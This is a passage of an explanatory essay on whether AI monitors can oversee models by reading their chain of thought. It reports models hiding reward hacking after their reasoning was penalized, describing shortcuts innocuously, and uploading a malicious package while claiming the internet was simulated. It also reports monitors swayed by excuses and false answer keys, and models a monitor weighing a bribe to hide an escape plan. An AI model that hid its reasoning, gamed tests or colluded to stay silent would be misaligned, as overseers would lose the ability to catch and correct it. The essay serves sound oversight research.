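The second condition can fail gradually. Before reasoning models, language models learned almost entirely from examples and judgments that came from people. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards the right answer however the model reached it, so reasoning in a private shorthand gets the same reward as reasoning in clear English. If the developer also penalizes long reasoning to save money, the shorthand gets a higher reward.

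Davies and Bearman cite research that found leading models already using words in ways that look unnatural to human readers. In a report on one case of agent misbehavior, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' own words.

To track the drift, Davies and Bearman propose a legibility score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). A language model assigns the scores after its developers have checked its judgment against human ratings. The score measures only whether a person could follow the text without outside help, not whether the reasoning is correct or honest. An average score can hide a few unintelligible transcripts, which may be the ones that matter. If 95 transcripts out of 100 score 4 and the other five score 0, the average is still 3.8.

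The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra writes its reasoning in a more compressed style than its predecessors. People can generally understand it, but it contains phrases with no clear meaning more often. The institute tested single replies, but it also has preliminary evidence that the reasoning may become less legible later in a long task. That would make monitoring harder, because agents do most of their work in long tasks.

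If a model's reasoning drifts into text that the monitor cannot read, the monitor can flag the passage for that reason alone. A developer can then see that something has gone wrong, but a false explanation gives no such warning if it is clear and sensible.

### Justifications written after the fact

Faithfulness, the third condition, can fail in three ways. The most familiar is rationalization, in which the model reaches an answer first and then writes plausible reasons for it. To test for this, researchers might ask a model to diagnose a rash, then ask again with an added cue, such as a remark that the patient suspects an allergy. If the diagnosis changes to allergy and the chain of thought discusses only the symptoms, it has left out what changed the answer.

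A less familiar failure is scaffolding, where writing a chain of thought helps the model even though the words don't express its reasoning. This can happen because each token the model writes gives the network another pass through its layers. A monitor can't check that reasoning by reading the text. To detect scaffolding, researchers delete or alter steps in the chain of thought and let the model continue. If it still reaches the right answer, it probably didn't depend on what those steps said.

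A model might also hide information in its choice or order of words, a technique known as steganography. Researchers can test for this by rewording the chain of thought while keeping its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse, the original wording carried something that an ordinary reader would miss.

None of these tests detects all three failures, so Davies and Bearman ask for a set of tests, run both before and after the later stages of training. Comparing the results would also show whether that training made the failures worse. No leading developer publishes such a set.

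OpenAI found something close to rationalization in its tests of Astra. In one test, researchers added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers overall, but the chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of it. A monitor that reads one transcript at a time is unlikely to detect this. If an opinion raises the share of "yes" answers from 50% to 70%, most of the "yes" answers would have been "yes" anyway, and nothing in the transcripts distinguishes the rest. Oddly, Astra's final answers on this test mentioned the patient's opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

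Astra also tends to describe its shortcuts in more innocuous terms than GPT-5.6 Sol does. When a coding task was impossible to complete honestly, Sol was more likely to write that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same sort of workaround as normal code modularization. OpenAI does not treat this as proof of deliberate concealment, and it may not be deliberate, since people also write this way when they have convinced themselves that a shortcut is legitimate. But a monitor that looks for explicit admissions will find fewer of them in Astra's reasoning.

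The results on steganography are more encouraging. OpenAI gave both models math problems that Astra cannot solve without writing, and told them to work on these secretly during ordinary programming jobs. Astra solved some, but a monitor with the full transcript noticed every time. As the argument from necessity predicts, reasoning that a model needs to write down is still hard to hide, even for a model that can do far more without writing.

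### What the companies reported in 2026

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor." In September, its system card for Astra reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models."

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol served as the monitor and answered questions about what the overseen model had done. Depending on the test, it had to judge whether a hint planted by the researchers had influenced the model's answer, which method the model had used to solve a problem, or whether the model had cheated. The researchers ran each test showing the monitor the chain of thought alone, the actions alone, and everything together.

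The monitor did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning when it saw only the chain of thought. It also did worse on Astra when it saw everything. It did better on Astra when it saw only the actions, partly because Astra was worse at hiding the confidential figures that both models leaked in one test.

Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. When its chains of thought were as long as its predecessor's, the gap mostly closed, except on a few tests such as the one with the patient's opinion. This suggests that a developer could recover some monitorability by having the model think longer, though its answers would be slower and more expensive.

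OpenAI also measured controllability, a model's ability to shape its chain of thought on request, using harmless instructions such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lowercase. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. When asked not to think about a history question while answering it, Astra filled its chain of thought with sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, and still answered correctly. This ability doesn't mean a model is hiding anything, but a model would need it to do so. In one test, merely telling Astra that a monitor was reading its chain of thought made it write much less.

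OpenAI released Astra anyway, on the grounds that it is better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company reran 54,218 internal coding tasks in simulation, and a monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra against 73 for its predecessor, a drop of 53%. But Astra is harder to monitor, so the monitor may have missed a larger share of its serious actions. If it caught 80% of serious actions by GPT-5.6 Sol and only 60% of those by Astra, and every flag were correct, the real numbers would be about 91 and 57, still a drop of 38%. The true correction is probably smaller, because many serious actions are obvious without the chain of thought, but OpenAI's evidence that Astra behaves better still depends on how well the monitor works on it.

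OpenAI says it will accept further degradation of monitoring only up to a limit, unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it has not said what the limit is. TNW (2026) noted that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had a public exchange about the problem that September, came from organizations whose researchers had co-written the 2025 paper on monitorability. OpenAI did publish its monitorability results, as that paper had recommended, and in considerable detail.

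Anthropic has raised similar concerns, particularly about its most powerful models, the Mythos class. Davies and Bearman report that, under the prompt that worked best, Claude Mythos 5.1 showed "slightly increased" controllability compared with the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic's automated audits also consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, although its more powerful models have been doing better.

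Google's assessment of Gemini 4 Argon, released in October, was more mixed. Davies and Bearman quote the company as calling Argon's monitorability "more challenging compared to past models", while describing the chain of thought as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation." Google also found Argon no more controllable than Gemini 3.1 Pro after adjusting for reasoning length. This is limited reassurance because, as Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Gemini 3.1 Pro is itself extremely controllable, more so than any current model. Cheng adds that nobody knew this when it came out because the test did not yet exist.

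These results don't establish whose models are easiest to read, but they all indicate that models are becoming harder to monitor. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, based on the institute's own pre-release testing.

### The Google training accident

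If a monitor finds a model planning to cheat, the obvious remedy is to penalize the model for it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means collecting the reward without doing the task as intended. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, but it let Google see what such a penalty does.

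Over the course of training, the count of hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while the features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone tracking only the count of terms would have concluded that the penalty was working.

The figures look worse together. If the model began with 100 shortcuts, and the 26% rise in those features means 26% more shortcuts, it would have left 11 of 100 unmentioned at the start and 46 of 126 at the end. A perfect monitor that read only the chain of thought would have caught 89% of the shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end.

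Google compares this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. Two small runs can't establish how large the effect would be in a leading model, but the direction is what one would expect from how reinforcement learning works.

In a hypothetical coding task, a model gets a reward of 1 if the tests pass. An honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time, and rigging the tests always succeeds. The developer can apply a penalty of 0.8 for rigging, based either on what the model writes in its chain of thought or on what a check finds in the finished code.

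| What the model does | Average reward with no penalty | Penalty on the written reasoning | Penalty on the finished code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Rigs the tests and writes about it | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rigs the tests without writing about it | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

With no penalty, the model cheats but gains nothing by leaving the cheating out of its reasoning. Penalizing the reasoning makes silent cheating the best option by a wide margin. If the penalty applies to the finished code instead, honesty is the best option, provided the check finds the rigged tests. Developers want to penalize the reasoning because their checks on the code often miss cheating, but in those cases the penalty teaches the model to hide it.

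A developer should therefore not use a monitor's verdict to train the reasoning it reads. The developer can still use the verdict to block an action, alert a person or throw away a training run. They can also repair the task that made cheating possible, though Korbak and colleagues warn that even this may have a drawback. If developers keep repairing the loopholes that models write about, the habits that survive from one training run to the next will tend to be ones the models don't mention. This pressure is presumably much weaker than a direct penalty, and leaving known loopholes open would be worse.

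Training the reasoning directly might make a model much safer, and Korbak and colleagues accept that a developer could reasonably give up a little monitorability for a large gain in safety. But the developer would need evidence from outside the chain of thought to confirm the gain, because this training would make the reasoning look cleaner whether the model had improved or had only stopped mentioning its shortcuts.

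Keeping the monitor's verdict out of training may also not be enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought, yet Astra's ability to control what it writes there grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is also quite confident that architectural changes do not explain the difference from earlier models. The increase in control coincided with Astra's growing ability to work without writing anything, and OpenAI is still investigating the cause.

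## What a weaker monitor fails to understand

A model can write out its reasoning in full and the monitor can still fail to understand it. In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a version of this problem, called informed oversight, in which the overseer can fail even though it is smarter than the system it oversees. In his example, an overseer that wants original pictures will reward a copy if it has never seen the picture the agent copied.

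*Informed oversight*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, makes the same point with a Sudoku that has many solutions because it has so few starting digits. The agent finds one solution and shows the overseer only part of the grid. The overseer should approve if that part belongs to some complete solution. It can solve the puzzle itself several times, but most of its solutions will disagree with the agent's fragment, which doesn't show that the fragment is wrong. The overseer is capable enough to solve the puzzle, but it lacks the full grid that the agent had when it chose the fragment.

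The obvious remedy is to let the overseer see the agent's thoughts. Here that means the complete grid, which the overseer can verify by checking the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes and making sure the starting digits are in place. A child can do this, even if finding the solution took a long search. The strongest reason to use weak monitors is probably that following an argument is often much easier than finding it, so a monitor may be able to oversee work it could never do itself. A chain of thought in plain English also mostly removes the objection, made in Arbital's article, that the overseer would need to understand how the agent's mind is built.

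In another, less encouraging example from the article, an overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. Anyone who finds a message can prove that a picture is bad, but there is no short proof that a picture is clean. A comment under the article points out that realistic cases have arguments on both sides, and that the hard part is getting the arguments against.

A chain of thought is a poor source of reasons against an action, because a model that is about to do something mostly writes down reasons for doing it. In the billing job, the overseen model might delete 300 accounts and give four sensible reasons for thinking they are duplicates. If the accounts have different tax numbers and the model never mentions this, a monitor can follow every step and still be convinced that the accounts are duplicates.

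### What a perfect reader would gain

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, worked out how much an ideal monitor could learn from the chain of thought. They compare its accuracy when it reads the user's prompt and the chain of thought with its accuracy when it reads the prompt alone. The difference, δ, obeys

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 × I)

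where I is the information that the chain of thought carries about the misbehavior, beyond what the prompt already reveals. The right-hand side means that if the text contains no such information, no monitor can get any help from it, however able the monitor is. The left-hand side means that reading more never hurts an ideal monitor, which can always ignore what it has read.

Real monitors have no such guarantee. Anwar and colleagues trace these monitors' shortfall to two kinds of error. The "information gap" is the monitor's failure to work out from the reasoning what the overseen model will do, for instance because the reasoning is in a private code. The "elicitation error" is its failure to judge the behavior correctly even when it knows what the model will do. Vague instructions, a lack of ability or a misleading excuse can cause this. A monitor's accuracy falls short of the ideal by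 at most the square root of twice the sum of the two errors. If the errors add up to 0.02 on the logarithmic scale used in information theory, the monitor's accuracy is at most 20 percentage points below the ideal.

The information gap and the elicitation error also have different remedies. The information gap is small when the monitor can predict the overseen model well, and it disappears when a model monitors itself, but then the monitor isn't independent. A more capable monitor, more thinking time and clearer instructions all reduce the elicitation error. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem at present, because current models are bad at hiding meaning in their wording.

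### Excuses that a small monitor accepts

*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) found a monitor that did worse when it read the reasoning than when it did not, which could never happen with an ideal monitor.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to teach Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model that Meta released in 2024, habits they would later forbid. In one setting they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In four others they rewarded it for always recommending the same side of a choice, such as a larger payment later over a smaller one now. Then they gave each trained model a "constitution", a list of principles that contradicted its habit, and had it reason before answering.

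As training went on, the models broke the constitution more often and wrote increasingly strained justifications. One model's justification was that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so raise awareness of racism.

The monitor was the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, without the extra training. Howe and Carroll had it judge whether each response respected the spirit of the constitution, first with only the constitution and the final answer, then with the reasoning added. They counted the cases in which it caught the violation from the answer but judged the response acceptable after the reasoning was added. The count rose during training in all five settings. The trend disappeared when they used a more capable Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as the monitor. It made this error in at most two cases out of about 60, no matter how long the overseen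 model had trained.

Psychologists call this sort of thinking motivated reasoning. The reasoner starts with a conclusion it wants, plays up the reasons for it and plays down the reasons against it. Howe and Carroll argue that this is a different problem from unfaithfulness. A motivated chain of thought may be faithful, because the model did reach its answer through the biased reasoning it wrote down. A developer could therefore run every test of faithfulness and find nothing wrong.

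Escalation doesn't help much either, since the stronger model never sees the cases whose excuses persuaded the small one.

The experiment is extreme because every training example rewarded behavior that the constitution later forbade, which no developer would do on purpose. Howe and Carroll also ran each experiment only once. In the main version, they asked the model for its answer before it worked through the principles, which invites rationalization. When they simply told it to follow the constitution, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly. The tasks were also easy enough to do without a chain of thought. Harder tasks might make rationalizing more difficult, but nobody has shown that they do.

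Some evidence suggests that the bias leaves a trace inside the network. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, on cases where a model took its answer from a hint and justified it without mentioning the hint. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than a monitor that read the whole text using GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. Probes applied before the reasoning began did about as well as that monitor.

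### Mythos 5 and the simulated internet

Anthropic's offline monitor is much more capable, but it would have missed one of three break-ins because it was fooled in the same way. In that break-in, which happened during a cybersecurity exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. The model had been told in the exercise's instructions that it had no internet access. It did have access, but it kept writing that everything it saw was part of a simulation.

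The monitor, built on the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, flagged only about 1% of the actions in the transcript. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and showed the monitor only the instructions, the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading. Its behavior looks more like bias than lying to its monitor. Investigators showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident without the rest of the transcript, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly acknowledged such signs at about 1% of its actions. At one point it said that a page "smells like the REAL internet", and one action later it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. It could evidently recognize the evidence, but the plan it was carrying out depended on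 interpreting that evidence differently.

Anthropic has some doubts about the model's sincerity. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools for interpreting its activations also gave weak evidence that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state. Its reasoning is probably still best described as sincere but biased, and the monitor could go wrong even if the model wasn't lying.

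People also took Claude's stated beliefs at face value. Anthropic's first report on the break-ins, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributed them to Claude's belief that the targets were part of the exercise. The company has since written that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed."

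Another of the break-ins is a reason for monitors to keep reading the chain of thought, because Anthropic would likely have missed it otherwise. An internal research model also attacked real systems, and the same monitor flagged it, probably only because the model eventually wrote in its chain of thought that it was doing harm.

A developer could run the monitor both ways and raise an alarm if either reading looks bad, which would have caught both cases. This means paying for a second reading and accepting more false alarms. If each reading has a false positive rate of 1%, the combined rate is between 1% and 2%, which is a lot of extra work at the volumes large companies handle.

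### When the answer isn't in the text

In both of those cases, the monitor had the information it needed but misjudged it. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) studied models whose reasoning mostly left out the information that mattered.

They trained three open models, each on three tasks, with a reward that contradicted the instructions:

- In a writing task, the instructions set a word limit and the reward went to answers that exceeded it.
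- In a judging task, the instructions asked for a fair comparison of two responses, and the reward favored whichever came from Google's Gemini over Anthropic's Claude.
- In a coding task, the instructions asked for a correct program and the reward went to programs that passed some of the ten tests but not all.

Control versions of the same models were trained on a reward that matched the instructions. By the end of training, the models with the flawed reward took the rewarded shortcut 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the control models.

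The models' chains of thought gave little sign of the shortcuts they took. In the writing task, some models reasoned about staying within the length limit and then wrote answers three times as long. In some of the coding runs, the reasoning shrank to a phrase like "Output code". A monitor built on gpt-5.6-luna, which saw the task and the chain of thought but not the output, caught only 18% of the shortcuts.

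Yan and Hewitt also tried gpt-4.1-mini, an older and weaker monitor. They scored both monitors with two variants of g-mean², which rewards recall and penalizes false alarms. One variant tests whether the monitor flags the shortcuts that the flawed reward caused, and the other tests whether it can tell which reward the model had trained on. The stronger monitor raised the average from 0.04 to 0.13 on one variant and from 0.05 to 0.17 on the other, but flipping a coin would get about 0.25.

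The gain varied by task. In the writing task, the stronger monitor detected when a plan listed so many topics that the answer was bound to be long. In the coding task, it could check a draft program if the chain of thought contained one. In the judging task, the models seldom mentioned their preference for Gemini, and the stronger monitor did hardly any better than the weaker one.

Changing how the models wrote their reasoning improved detection more than changing the monitor did. Yan and Hewitt had a language model compare high-scoring and low-scoring outputs from the first training run and guess what the reward favored. They then retrained the models from the beginning, including this guess in the prompt for half of the attempts and teaching the models to reason the same way without it. The models began to write statements like "We need to produce buggy solution". Recall rose from 18% to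 85% with the same monitor.

The table gives the first of the two scores, averaged over the three models.

| Task | gpt-4.1-mini, ordinary training | gpt-5.6-luna, ordinary training | gpt-5.6-luna, after retraining with the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Judging | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Coding | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

The retraining has a cost. The monitor also began to flag some of the control models, especially in the judging task, where even an accurate description of the correct reward sounded suspicious. (It asked for something close to a tie regardless of quality, because Yan and Hewitt had picked pairs that people liked equally.)

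The low scores also overstate what a company would miss in practice. A monitor with access to the output could have caught every violation of the word limit by counting words. The experiment measures how much the chain of thought contains, and it shows fairly clearly that when the relevant fact is missing, even a better monitor can only guess at it from side effects, such as a long list of topics.

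### Checking physics at the frontier

A monitor's ability should matter much more when a solution shows every step. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions for AI systems. Three leading models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each answered every question in numbered steps. Physicists looked for the first false step in each solution, as did AI models in a separate debate, and the lead author settled the disagreements. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 reached a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error along the way.

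Eight monitors then read the solutions without being told the answers. Each monitor's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of its recall and the share of sound solutions it passes, so guessing gives 0.5. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.525 and Qwen3-32B 0.528, barely better than guessing. DeepSeek had a recall of 97%, but only because it flagged nearly everything, including 92% of the sound solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.795 and Claude Fable 5 0.844. Even Fable 5 missed more than a quarter of the flawed solutions, though they contained ordinary mistakes that nobody had tried to hide.

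Monitors also find it easier to flag a flawed solution than to identify what is wrong with it. On average, they identified the exact false step in only 26% of the flawed solutions. When they had to judge each step without seeing the later ones, as a live monitor would, they did slightly worse, and the weaker monitors raised many false alarms.

Yeadon and colleagues then gave the monitors the correct answers, and average balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 to 0.796. About a third of the gain came from passing more of the sound solutions. The rest came from higher recall on solutions with wrong answers, which a monitor can catch by comparing the last line with the key, without checking the argument. On the 24 solutions with a right answer but a false step, recall didn't improve and may have fallen a little.

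To test how much the monitors relied on the answer key, the researchers gave seven of them a false key for 82 solutions with wrong answers, presenting each solution's own wrong answer as the correct one. The monitors flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than with the true key, and 39 points less often than with no key. Being more capable did not protect a monitor: Fable 5 flagged 83% of the solutions without a key but 19% with the false one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 84% to 27%. In 177 cases, a monitor without a key had found the exact false step. Given the false key, the same monitors passed the solution in 55% of those cases, compared with 1% when they had the true key.

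The effect also worked in reverse. When the researchers paired sound solutions with a wrong answer key, the monitor's flagging rate rose by 58 points, and in most of the newly flagged cases it identified a correct step in the middle of the argument as the error.

Official answer keys contain mistakes, though it is understandable for a monitor to trust one it has been told is correct. The researchers judged 16 of the 99 answers they reviewed closely to be wrong or physically defective. A monitor at work will rarely have an answer key, but it can rely on other statements, such as instructions saying that the internet in an exercise isn't real.

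### The backdoors that looked like features

A small pilot experiment from 2026 compared how well monitors of several sizes judged records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempting 20 programming tasks, some of which contained a catch. Detection rose roughly with size, from 12% for Llama 3.1 8B to 50% for Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 4.5. Those two also had by far the highest false positive rates of the seven monitors in the main comparison, 42% and 58%.

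The monitors look useless on those figures because the experimenter had not thought of one kind of misbehavior when labeling the cases. Some of the tests were faulty, and Sonnet changed them, although editing the test file was outside its task. Both monitors kept objecting to this, and each correct flag counted as a false alarm. The experimenter found the mistake by reading the monitors' explanations. Correcting the labels brought both false alarm rates almost to zero.

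For most of the monitors, the percentages come from only eight bad cases and twelve supposedly clean ones, so 12% means one bad case caught. DeepSeek's V3 caught three (38%) and R1, a version of it that reasons before answering, caught two (25%). That difference is too small to show that reasoning makes monitors easier to fool.

In four tasks, the user asked for a backdoor, a hidden way into the program, and described it as a documented feature. None of the seven monitors flagged any of the four. R1 reasoned that the user had requested the feature and that the agent was following instructions. An eighth monitor, Qwen3.6 27B, caught three of the four with no false alarms, although it is much smaller than some of the monitors that caught none. To catch these backdoors, a monitor has to consider that the instructions themselves may be part of the problem, and being larger doesn't seem to guarantee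 that it will.

### Gap or threshold

Researchers who use weak models to judge debates between stronger ones have had the same problem. They found it very hard, by prompting alone, to get a weak judge to seriously consider that a debater might be lying. The judge often sided with the dishonest debater despite clear evidence. The problem mostly went away with a more capable judge. The researchers suspect that a good monitor needs a basic level of ability, which includes being able to suppose that what it reads is false, and that many weaker models fall below that level. They had not seriously tried training the weak judge, which might also have fixed the problem.

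A monitor might fail because its own capability is too low, or because it is too far behind the model it oversees, however capable it is. If the first explanation is right, the capability gap matters less than it seems to. Both explanations could fit every monitor in use today but imply different results for future ones.

Suppose that three generations of overseen models score 100, 150 and 200 on an ability scale, and that a developer has a well-tested monitor that scores 70. On the gap view, if a monitor can be at most 40 points behind, this one works for the first generation and fails for the next two. On the threshold view, if a monitor only needs to score 60, it works for all three, and the developer can keep using it. If monitors instead improve in step with the overseen models, the gap view predicts that monitoring stays about as good as it is now. The threshold view predicts that weak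 monitors get better at monitoring until they pass the required level, after which the gap can widen without doing harm.

Howe and Carroll's result favors a threshold. Their small monitor was the same model as the one it oversaw, minus some training, so a gap in ability can hardly explain its failures. The evidence is slightly less clear because a monitor so similar to the overseen model may also share its blind spots. The physics study can't distinguish between the two views because the overseen models stayed the same while the monitors varied, so a more able monitor always had a smaller gap as well.

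OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra come closer to the right experiment because the same monitor read the reasoning of two models of different ability. The monitor did worse on Astra, the more capable model, as the gap view predicts. But this was mostly because Astra wrote less, which suggests that the monitor had too little text to read rather than that it was too weak to understand it.

Very capable monitors still fail, which is a problem for the threshold view. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted Mythos 5's account, though it can surely consider that a chain of thought might be misleading. Fable 5 can check a physics derivation better than any other monitor in the study, but it still deferred to a false answer key. Perhaps these monitors were able to doubt what they read but didn't, in which case better instructions or training might be enough. Anthropic now runs an additional monitor with instructions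 aimed at incidents of this kind.

The threshold may also rise as the overseen model improves. A more capable model can presumably write better excuses, which a monitor would need more ability to see through. Howe and Carroll say it is unclear whether future leading models will be able to catch motivated reasoning in models of similar size. If the threshold rises with every new overseen model, it is hard to distinguish from a limit on how far the monitor can lag behind that model.

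Both views may be partly right, given the two kinds of error that Anwar and colleagues describe. The information gap depends on how well the monitor can predict the particular model it oversees, so it may well grow as that model becomes more capable than the monitor and its reasoning becomes more compressed. Elicitation error depends more on the monitor itself, and a fixed level of ability could be enough to keep it small. As long as models reason in fairly plain English, elicitation error should be larger than the information gap, and the threshold view should be the better guide.

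How long that lasts depends on whether *u* from the original dilemma, the least ability a monitor needs to follow the reasoning, stays constant or rises. If it stays constant, a developer needs to find only one monitor that is capable enough and still dependable, and can then use it for years. If it rises, the developer has to choose a more capable monitor for each new overseen model and check again whether that monitor will report what it finds.

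## Why a more capable monitor might be tempted to stay silent

Suppose the monitored model in the billing job finds a way to copy itself to a server outside the company. It writes the plan in its chain of thought and adds an offer to the monitor. If the monitor passes the transcript, the model will later spend part of whatever it gains on whatever the monitor wants. A weak monitor might not work out what the plan would achieve or what the offer was worth. A more capable one could understand both and then tell the engineer that there was nothing to report.

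"Tempted" here means only that silence would serve the monitor's aims better than reporting, whether or not the monitor feels anything. The argument is mostly theoretical, but researchers have begun to test how current models treat the models they judge.

### Four premises

The argument holds only if the monitor has aims beyond its task, the overseen model can offer to advance those aims, the monitor has some reason to believe the offer, and people probably won't notice the monitor's silence.

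An aim is anything a model reliably acts to bring about, such as getting more computing time or avoiding retraining. Developers can't easily check which aims training has produced. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano accepts that rewarding a model for something doesn't generally make it want the reward. He also accepts that, beyond some level of ability, models with very different motivations would all behave well in training, because that is how a model keeps its influence. A monitor with an excellent record could therefore still have aims that nobody intended.

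It is less obvious that a more capable monitor would have such aims. The most likely reason it would is that a developer who wants a very capable monitor will probably adapt one of the most capable general-purpose models, which have been trained to pursue goals through long tasks. Reading transcripts doesn't require that training, but the monitor would inherit whatever aims came with it.

The overseen model owns nothing, so in return for silence it could only offer the monitor a share of what it would gain if its plan succeeded. It could easily convey the offer, because the monitor reads everything it writes. But people can read the same text, and an open offer would reveal the plan to them. The overseen model would have to hide the offer in its wording, or leave it unstated and rely on the monitor to work out how it could benefit from a successful escape.

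The fourth premise is the easiest to accept. Normally nobody rereads the transcripts a monitor has passed, and a deliberate miss looks like an honest mistake. Claude Fable 5, the best monitor in the physics study, missed more than a quarter of the flawed solutions when it had nothing to gain by missing them. If a monitor honestly misses 25 of every 100 bad transcripts and deliberately passes one more, its recall falls from 75% to 74%, which is too small a difference for a test with a few hundred cases to detect.

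### When silence pays

A simple model shows how the premises combine. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Silence pays when

(1 − d) × s × k × B − d × L > R

where

- d is the chance that people catch the monitor staying silent,
- s is the chance that the overseen model's plan succeeds if nobody catches the monitor,
- k is the chance that the overseen model then keeps its promise,
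- B is what the promised benefit is worth to the monitor,
- L is what the monitor loses if people catch it, and
- R is what reporting is worth to it.

The first part of the left side is the expected value of the promise, and the second is the expected punishment. In both cases below, B is 100, L is 5 and R is 1.

| Situation | d | s | k | Value of silence | The monitor's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
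| Close checking, poor plan, doubtful promise | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −1.5 | Report |
| Little checking, good plan, fairly credible promise | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 26.5 | Stay silent |

The monitor has the same goals, equally strong, in both cases, and only its circumstances differ. A company that tested it in the first situation would see it report every time and might reasonably call it trustworthy. If the company then used the same monitor on a stronger model and audited it less, the monitor could stop reporting without having changed. If this argument is right, *b*, the greatest ability at which people can still rely on a monitor's reports, depends partly on the overseen model and could fall as that model becomes more likely to succeed.

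The second case is also hard to fix by changing one term. For reporting to become the better choice, people would have to catch the monitor about 83% of the time, or the monitor would have to put the chance of the promise being kept at about 3% or less. In the first case, the monitor would need to be more than 70% confident in the promise before silence became the better choice.

Greater ability could raise or lower several of the terms. A capable monitor can choose the transcripts where an honest mistake would look most plausible and write a convincing reason for passing them, and both lower d. But people also expect more of a capable monitor, so they may not believe that it failed to understand a simple plan.

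People can also raise d by staging offers. If nine offers in ten are fake and the monitor can't tell which, d is at least 0.9. At d = 0.9, the value of silence in the second case falls from 26.5 to −1.5. Genuine offers should be rare, so a company could stage many fake ones for each real one. But a more capable monitor will probably be better at recognizing the fakes.

The chance of success, s, depends mostly on the overseen model. A capable monitor might raise s by passing later transcripts too, or it might see that the plan was hopeless and report a model that a more gullible monitor would have protected. B could grow with ability if more capable models tend to form aims that extend further into the future and need more resources. L matters only to a monitor that cares about being retrained or switched off. A monitor with strong aims presumably would care, because retraining could remove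 those aims.

Developers who train a model to be honest are most directly trying to raise R. The formula allows R to be large, since a monitor could value an accurate report far more than anything the overseen model could promise. Most human auditors don't calculate the expected value of a bribe each time they open a file. Similarly, a monitor that refuses to deceive the people it reports to has an R too large for any offer to exceed.

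If B is zero, the promise is worth nothing to the monitor and the left side is −d × L, which can't be above zero. Any positive R is then enough to make the monitor report, even if the plan is certain to succeed, the promise is certain to be kept and nobody is checking. No increase in ability changes this, so the monitor's aims matter more to the argument than its intelligence. But nobody can measure B directly, and reporting behavior doesn't always reveal it, since in the first case above a monitor with a B of 100 reports just as dependably as one with a B of zero.

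### Tirole's supervisor

Economists have studied the same problem in companies. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) argues that coalitions inside an organization can greatly reduce supervision and honest communication. His model has a principal who owns the business, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who observes the agent and reports to the principal.

The agent's job may be easy or hard, and the principal can't tell which. If it is easy, the agent can pretend it is hard and collect full pay for little effort. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the job is easy, which it can hide but can't forge, so the agent has a reason to pay the supervisor to hide it.

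Suppose the pretense is worth $10,000 to the agent. The agent can then offer the supervisor anything up to $10,000, and the principal has to pay the supervisor at least that much for producing the proof. Later versions of the model allow for the fact that bribes are awkward to pay. If secrecy eats up 40% of the money, the most that can reach the supervisor is $6,000, and a reward of $6,000 is enough. The rule is that

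reward for reporting ≥ share of the bribe that gets through × the agent's gain from concealment

When the principal follows the rule, nobody pays a bribe, but the possibility of one still costs the principal money.

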